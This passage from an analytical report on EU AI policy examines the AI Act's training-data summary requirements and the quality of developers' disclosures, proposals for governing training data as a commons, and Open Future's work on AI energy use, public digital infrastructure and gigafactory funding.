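Warso's own example resembles the second row. She imagined a model trained mostly on text, where the volume of text would push image and video sites off the list. In January, she and Gahntz had worried instead that text would be underreported beside bulkier video. Either can happen, depending on the unit of measurement, which the template doesn't specify. Warso noticed this too, and feared that companies would choose whichever unit let them disclose least.

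Separate lists solve most of the problem, because nobody then has to compare a page with a video. They also add no length, since the example gives 110 names either way. The vaguer wording does not seem to protect any legitimate interest.

The list also covers only sites that a developer crawled itself or paid someone to crawl, which is a particular limit for text. A developer that downloads Common Crawl reports it as a public data set without listing its domains. Readers can still look up the sites in the archive if the developer says which snapshots it used.

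### When the duty applies

Providers of models placed on the EU market since 2 August 2025 must publish a summary by the date of release. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027, and they may leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or too burdensome to retrieve. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

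Warso expected companies to exploit the later deadline by presenting new models as updates of old ones. The rules leave some room for this because a summary for a modified model may cover only the data used for the modification. If the original model dates from before August 2025, readers may have to wait until 2027 to learn about most of the training data.

The law firm Sorainen reports that the AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed certain rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models still began on time, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

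### The first disclosures

Four months after the duty took effect, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (Warso and Keller, 2025) quoted in full the short paragraphs on training data that accompanied OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral 3 Large. OpenAI's paragraph mentioned public information from the internet, information obtained through partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers, but named no data set. This is close to what Birch's developer disclosed, which was only "publicly available data". OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all signed the Code of Practice.

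Warso and Keller offered two explanations. The companies might be waiting for a competitor to go first while the AI Office had no power to act. They might also be reluctant to admit that they all train on much the same material: everything public they can get. Proper summaries would then list almost identical domains and reveal no real competitive secrets. If so, Warso and Keller suggested, lawmakers might focus less on fitting data collection into copyright law and more on sharing the resulting value with the people and institutions that sustain public information.

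The second explanation would strengthen their case on trade secrets, but they gave no evidence that the data sets are so alike. The companies had not published the lists that would settle the question.

Smaller developers had done better. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) drew up 242 metrics from the official template, such as whether the provider gives its name and whether it gives contact details. One evaluator scores each metric 0, 0.5 or 1, and a second checks the result. The scores, weighted by importance, feed into two grades: "transparency" (clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness) and "usefulness" (accessibility and ease of understanding).

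By January 2026 they had found five documents to grade.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A (93%) | A+ (97%) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ (87%) | A (95%) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ (83%) | B+ (86%) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | B+ (88%) | C+ (71%) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D (33%) | F (25%) |

Microsoft's document for Phi-4 omitted whole sections. Under a question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft did not call the document a public summary under the Act, but the team graded it because its structure resembled the template and readers might mistake it for such a summary.

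Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. There were still none in March, when they published *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026). They argued that if small teams could complete the template without being overburdened, rich companies could too. This answers complaints about the official template well, but it doesn't prove that the blueprint would be manageable, because the blueprint requires a good deal more.

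Gahntz co-wrote the blueprint, and Mozilla supported the research, so the study is not an independent test of Warso's position. The metrics follow the Commission's template, which limits this problem. However, the team scored optional fields as if they were mandatory, to reward extra disclosure, so a mediocre grade does not prove a breach.

A high grade doesn't prove that a summary discloses much, either. Bria AI trained its model only on licensed data, and the template requires almost no information about such data. Its summary earned an A for usefulness, but an author who wanted to know whether a publisher had licensed her work might not find the publisher's name in it.

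### Since enforcement began

The large developers did publish summaries once the AI Office's powers were due to take effect. On 7 August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral, among others. Blankvoort and Pandit belong to the Lab, which is based at Trinity College Dublin. The timing fits Warso and Keller's first explanation, that companies were waiting while delay had no consequences for them.

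The summaries were mostly poor. The typical grade was C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider listed the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires it. Most reported using Common Crawl without saying which version, so readers could not look up the sites there either. Mistral did not identify its crawlers, and website owners need that information to block them. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use certain measures to filter illegal content, an answer similar to what Warso had predicted. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page, separate from its model documentation.

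The number of published summaries has since grown faster than their quality. The AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models for which the lab believes one is missing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark each have a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Smaller developers still have the top grades, such as the French company Pleias, which has an A+ for both.

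The AI Office prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue" with the provider, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

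Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that more than thirty companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a formal request receives another, and can then be fined for not replying.

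These powers can address only some of Warso's complaints. The AI Office can already demand the missing domain lists and crawler names, because the template requires them. It cannot use the template to obtain the names of licensors or an account of how a developer filtered its data for quality. To require those, the Commission would have to revise the template. Its notice allows revisions, and Warso has said Open Future will press for them where necessary.

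## How to govern training data as a commons

A training-data summary shows what a developer has already used, but it does not determine who may use a collection and on what terms, or what the people in it can do about that use. Warso was working on those questions before the AI Act was final, and she and Tarkowski began with a case about photographs.

### Flickr photographs and facial recognition

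*AI_Commons* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2023) traces the use of pictures shared on Flickr under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse a work on simple standard conditions. By 2014 Flickr held almost 400 million such pictures. Researchers from Yahoo Labs, Snapchat and two other organisations put a quarter of them into a data set called YFCC100M. A consortium of research institutions and companies then used YFCC100M to make MegaFace, a set of 3 million photographs that became a leading resource for training and testing facial recognition. Hundreds of projects, some for surveillance or the military, used models trained on data sets like these.

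The licences cover copyright, so they offered little protection to the people whose faces were in MegaFace. Photographers chose the licences, often without giving the people in the pictures a say, and even full compliance would have made no difference to those people. Tarkowski and Warso write at first that the use seemed to respect the licences, but they later cite research by Adam Harvey, who found that data-set makers had failed to credit photographers and had misrepresented the licence terms.

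Photographers, Flickr, Creative Commons and the researchers had each looked after their own part, but nobody had made rules for the whole path from a snapshot to a surveillance system. Tarkowski and Warso call this a governance vacuum. When someone at a workshop in San Francisco asked who had dropped the ball, the answer was "Everyone did." Tarkowski and Warso hold the makers of data sets largely responsible and want rules on consent, access and research ethics on top of copyright. Such rules have to exist from the start. By the time MegaFace's makers took the data set down, other people had copies.

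Keller and Tarkowski had already described a wider version of the problem, which they call the paradox of open. Sharing a resource openly can weaken concentrated power, but it can also strengthen it. Everybody has the same right to download 100 million photographs, but the photographs are far more useful to a company with data centres to train a model on them and a product to put it in. Closing the resource wouldn't remove this advantage. Tarkowski and Warso (2024) point out in *Commons-based Data Set Governance for AI* that large companies also gain when good public data are scarce, because they own data or can buy them.

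### The white paper's six principles

They propose governing training data as a commons, which allows more choices than open or closed. They use the term "commons-based data set" in two senses. It can mean a data set built from resources that people already share in the public interest, such as Wikipedia. It can also mean a data set whose managers follow commons rules, even if some of its contents are not openly available, as with Dolma, a text collection from the Allen Institute for AI. A data set can easily fit one sense and not the other. MegaFace, for example, was built from openly licensed photographs, but nobody governed it.

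Copyright and personal data mostly determine how openly a data set can circulate. The white paper gives four typical scenarios.

| | Open | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Common Voice: voice recordings from volunteers | UK Biobank: biomedical data for health research |
| Non-personal data | Wikimedia: Wikipedia and its sister projects | HathiTrust: library collections, for computer analysis rather than reading |

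The rows are only a rough guide, since Wikipedia contains a great many biographies of living people. Six principles apply in all four scenarios.

| Principle | Mechanism | Real example |
|---|---|---|
| Share as much as possible, with necessary restrictions | Open licences, or gated access for users who apply and meet conditions | Findata, a Finnish authority, grants permits to use health data inside its secure system, Kapseli |
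| Document the data | Datasheets on sources, collection and processing | EleutherAI's datasheet for the Pile, a large text collection |
| Respect the choices of data subjects and creators | Consent, opt-outs, and permission for some uses but not others | The Digital Data Commons Privacy Pledge, a set of standard promises on matters such as deletion and limits on purpose |
| Protect the commons | Fair working conditions, and contributions from companies that profit | Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service for large commercial users of Wikipedia |
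| Ensure quality | Checks for bias and illegal content; labels that separate human from AI-made material | DeviantArt, an online art community that has required labels on AI-made work since 2023 |
| Establish a trusted institution and involve the community | A steward that controls access and negotiates with developers, and contributors who share in decisions | Te Hiku Media, a Māori non-profit that gathered voice recordings from speakers and wrote its own licence |

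The documentation principle applies however restricted the data are, and the blueprint is in effect a tool for documenting them. The principle of respecting people's choices has exceptions, chiefly for research. The Open Source Initiative's webinar summary, *Commons-based data governance*, lists only four of the six principles, leaving out documentation and the trusted institution. The institution is a serious omission because somebody has to carry out the other five principles.

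### An archive of interviews

An invented case shows what the principles would involve. An archive in Sicily holds 2,000 interviews with Sicilian-speaking fishermen, farm workers and sulphur miners, recorded between 1975 and 2015. A university, a two-person start-up that makes dictation software, and a large American developer of general-purpose models all want to use the recordings to train speech recognition. The speakers agreed to publication of 300 interviews. The consent forms for another 1,200 allow "research", and the archive has no forms for the other 500.

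The archive could put the 300 interviews online under an open licence, gate the 1,200 and hold back the rest. Open release is cheap, and the start-up could begin work the same day. But, in a repeat of the Flickr problem, anyone could then clone the voices, which a miner who agreed to publication in 1980 can't have had in mind. The archive would do better to publish those transcripts and gate all the audio, with a contract that forbids cloning. A secure system like Finland's would be safer, since developers would never hold the recordings, but a regional archive probably couldn't afford one.

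A datasheet would give the speakers' ages, sexes and home districts. The start-up might learn from it that four-fifths of the speakers are men over sixty, and that its software may therefore fail young women. In a village of 300 people these details can identify a speaker, so the archive should publish only totals by district. It should also require each developer to name the archive publicly. The official template does not require this, and without it the speakers' families could not find out who had used the recordings.

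To respect the speakers' choices, the archive could write to them or their families and ask permission for each use separately, so that someone could perhaps allow dictation software but refuse commercial voice assistants. Many letters would come back unopened. If the archive kept only the recordings with new consent, it might lose most of the oldest speakers, whose Sicilian is the hardest to find elsewhere. A research exception might cover the university, but it would hardly cover the American company. If a speaker withdraws later, deleting the tape would not remove the voice from a model that already exists.

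To protect the commons, the archive could give the university free access, charge the American company a substantial fee, and ask the start-up for corrected transcripts instead of money. The fee would pay for digitisation and for someone to handle applications. However, the company may decide it can get enough Sicilian from online videos. If it pays, the archive may come to depend on the company and find its next request hard to refuse.

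The start-up's transcripts may be poor because software trained mainly on Italian will tend to turn Sicilian words into Italian ones, and a later model would learn the errors. The archive should label machine-made transcripts and store them apart from the human ones until a Sicilian speaker has checked them. Checking an hour of speech can take several hours, so much of the collection might stay unchecked for years.

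The archive is the obvious trusted institution to make these decisions, because it has the tapes and people know it. It could give speakers' families, local councils and an association of Sicilian speakers seats on a board, with a veto over new commercial uses. But the association may favour the Sicilian of Palermo over that of the mining towns, and many miners' families may have emigrated. If the board meets only twice a year, the start-up could run out of money before it gets an answer.

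### Where the rules may not hold

Many open licences contain a share-alike clause, under which anyone who adapts a work must release the result on the same terms. Tarkowski and Warso concede that this clause "might not be valid further down the AI development lifecycle", so contributors may not be able to use it to make developers open the models they train. It is far from clear that a model is an adaptation of any one recording, and a developer that can rely on a copyright exception doesn't need the licence at all. Tarkowski and Warso reply that people must devise new mechanisms, including contributions of money. That is a fair answer, but *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025) still lists reciprocity and compensation among the areas that need work.

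Contracts avoid some of the difficulty, but they don't bind scrapers, who never sign them. The EU's copyright opt-out gives owners some protection, but according to the white paper it does not bind academic researchers. In their 2023 study, Tarkowski and Warso described how the company Stability AI built an image model with help from a research institute and the non-profit behind the LAION data set. They thought this could be seen as a way around the limits on commercial use. They also admitted that opt-outs achieve little once copies of a data set have spread.

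Commons rules for material already on the public web depend heavily on copyright law and developers' goodwill. The rules are much stronger for data that have never been online. Developers can't scrape unpublished tapes, so the Sicilian archive has the most bargaining power before it publishes them.

Tarkowski and Warso defend gating as a way to set finer permissions without excluding anyone in advance, though they acknowledge that access restrictions often keep a data set within a narrow group. A forty-hour application is a serious obstacle for two people, even if it is trivial for a company with a legal department. A standard form, a deadline for the decision and automatic approval for low-risk uses would help, but the white paper doesn't go into that detail.

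The trouble over the archive's board is also a matter of definition, because van Maanen, Ducuing and Fia (2024), in *Data commons*, define data commons as *communities* that collectively and sustainably govern data. They distinguish "thin" communities, such as businesses that share vehicle data because each needs it, from "thick" ones with a common language, culture and history. Te Hiku Media clearly works with a thick community. Dolma is harder to place, and Tarkowski and Warso name no community that governs it. Their white paper allows for a loose "group of people with a stake in the data set". That is realistic for web text, but such a group can't easily elect a board or refuse a request.

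Van Maanen and colleagues also doubt that a commons can resist the data market if its main business is supplying that market. By their reasoning, the archive should care less about the American company's fee than about whether Sicilian speakers get software they can use. They add that public regulation suits some problems better than a commons does. Voice cloning seems to be one of these, since a law could protect everybody, while the archive's contract can protect only 2,000 speakers, and only from the archive's own customers. Tarkowski and Warso would probably not object, since their 2023 study treats state regulation as part of data governance.

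### Energy use

The white paper extends its principle of protecting the commons to the environment, citing Warso's article *Addressing AI Energy Consumption* (2023). Warso found a gap in the EU's planned ecodesign rules, which set environmental standards for products. The draft defined products as "physical goods", which largely excluded software, although software affects how much electricity a device uses and how soon its owner has to replace it. She put digital technology's share of the world's electricity footprint at 6–7%.

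She wanted the EU to fund better methods of measuring software's energy use, and then to set binding efficiency requirements for software, including AI. She recognised that this might not be enough, because using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption as people find more uses for it (Jevons' paradox). Her third recommendation was therefore for digital policy to aim for "sufficiency", meaning restraint in use, instead of relying on green growth.

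The measurement proposal is the strongest, because regulators can't set a sensible limit on something they can't measure. The call for sufficiency follows from her argument, but she gave no rule or instrument to achieve it. She was also too quick to call green growth a myth, relying on agreement among ecological economists, a school already sceptical of growth.

The EU has since moved a little closer to her position on measuring energy use. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the models' known or estimated energy consumption, and a study for the Commission covers a possible energy label. However, the consumption figure is part of the technical documentation, so the open-source exemption frees many open models from this requirement.

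### Public money and infrastructure

A commons also needs servers and staff after its first grant runs out. In *Toward Public Digital Infrastructure*, Warso (2024) argued that the EU's short, project-based grants are poorly suited to maintenance. She proposed investment in "public digital infrastructure", which she defined by three features: open and interoperable access, a social or economic function that supports people and institutions, and government or civic participation in funding and control. She deliberately put "public" first. India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, is a huge digital infrastructure project, but critics have accused it of excluding vulnerable people from public services.

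Warso and Baumgartner (2025), in *Putting money where your mouth is?*, then examined what the EU was funding. In Horizon Europe, its main research programme, projects with keywords for AI, cybersecurity, the Internet of Things, blockchain or quantum technology had received €8.8 billion, or 24% of the money allocated by September 2024. Projects on openness, interoperability or repair had received about 6%. Of the 25 best-funded projects in the programme's digital, industry and space section, only one, a fund for open-source internet infrastructure, was developing something that could directly benefit the public.

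They recommended that the EU put public digital infrastructure ahead of "disruptive" technologies, tie support for industry to public needs, and assess technologies more critically. The figures support the claim that the money favours industry, though this is to be expected in a section partly devoted to industry. Their evidence of hype is more mixed. Their example of a call for virtual worlds whose uses nobody had yet defined is persuasive, but their objection that 6G received more than three times as much as 5G is weaker, because research programmes normally fund the next generation of a technology.

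Warso's 2026 work is mostly about AI gigafactories, very large computing centres that the EU wants to build with private partners. In February 2025 the Commission's president announced €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. In *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, Warso (2026) split the total into €50 billion from the Commission's side, largely from existing programmes, and €150 billion pledged by private investors on condition that AI rules were simplified. She suspected that much of the investors' money was coming to Europe anyway, in which case the EU was offering deregulation in return for very little. Venture funding for European AI companies rose from about $10 billion in 2024 to $17.5 billion in 2025, but this is equally consistent with her suspicion and the Commission's account.

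Better records would help settle such questions. In *From Frameworks to Factories*, Warso and Keseru (2026) asked the Commission to label AI spending consistently across all programmes, disclose who finally receives money that passes through banks and funds, and publish accessible ledgers for large public-private schemes. They also want more standardised disclosure of private investment. The EU's auditors recommended the labelling in 2024, but the Commission refused because of the cost and burden. A label would need a firm definition. When Warso and Keseru searched two commercial databases for European AI companies founded since 2020, they found 8,036 in one and 13,361 in the other.

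Warso's most specific proposal on industrial policy appears in Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* (2026). The EU spreads its support for AI adoption over eleven priority sectors in one strategy and fourteen areas in another. Warso would concentrate it on perhaps two or three, because hundreds of small grants give the public little influence over what companies build. She acknowledges that this means openly picking winners, but she does not name the sectors, and the political fight would be over which ones to choose. Bruegel's *Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) instead recommends that Europe regulate well and adopt the best AI from anywhere. This would avoid the expense of a race but leave Europe dependent on foreign suppliers, which worries Warso.

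The Commission opened the tender for gigafactories in the summer of 2026. Open Future's *Steering AI Investment* reports that the tender covers up to seven sites, with a headline cost of €30 billion and only about €1 billion in firm EU money. The EU and member states will promise to buy computing time rather than pay for construction directly, which gives the operators a guaranteed customer.

In Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), Warso pointed out that the tender allows large foreign cloud companies to serve as anchor customers. The services they run at the gigafactories may escape some of the conditions meant to keep the sites under European control. Public money could thus support the companies whose dominance it was supposed to reduce. The tender does require bidders to plan for a broader European customer base, but the value of that plan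 will depend on who the first customers are. Bids are due by 12 November, and the first selections are expected in early 2027.

In 2024, Tarkowski and Warso suggested introducing their principles through government funding and procurement rules. A public body could do this with its guaranteed computing time at a gigafactory, by offering it to developers that document their data and pay or otherwise support the archives that supply it. Warso's gigafactory articles do not propose this, although her February analysis lists the lack of large-scale "data stewardship infrastructures" among Europe's weaknesses.
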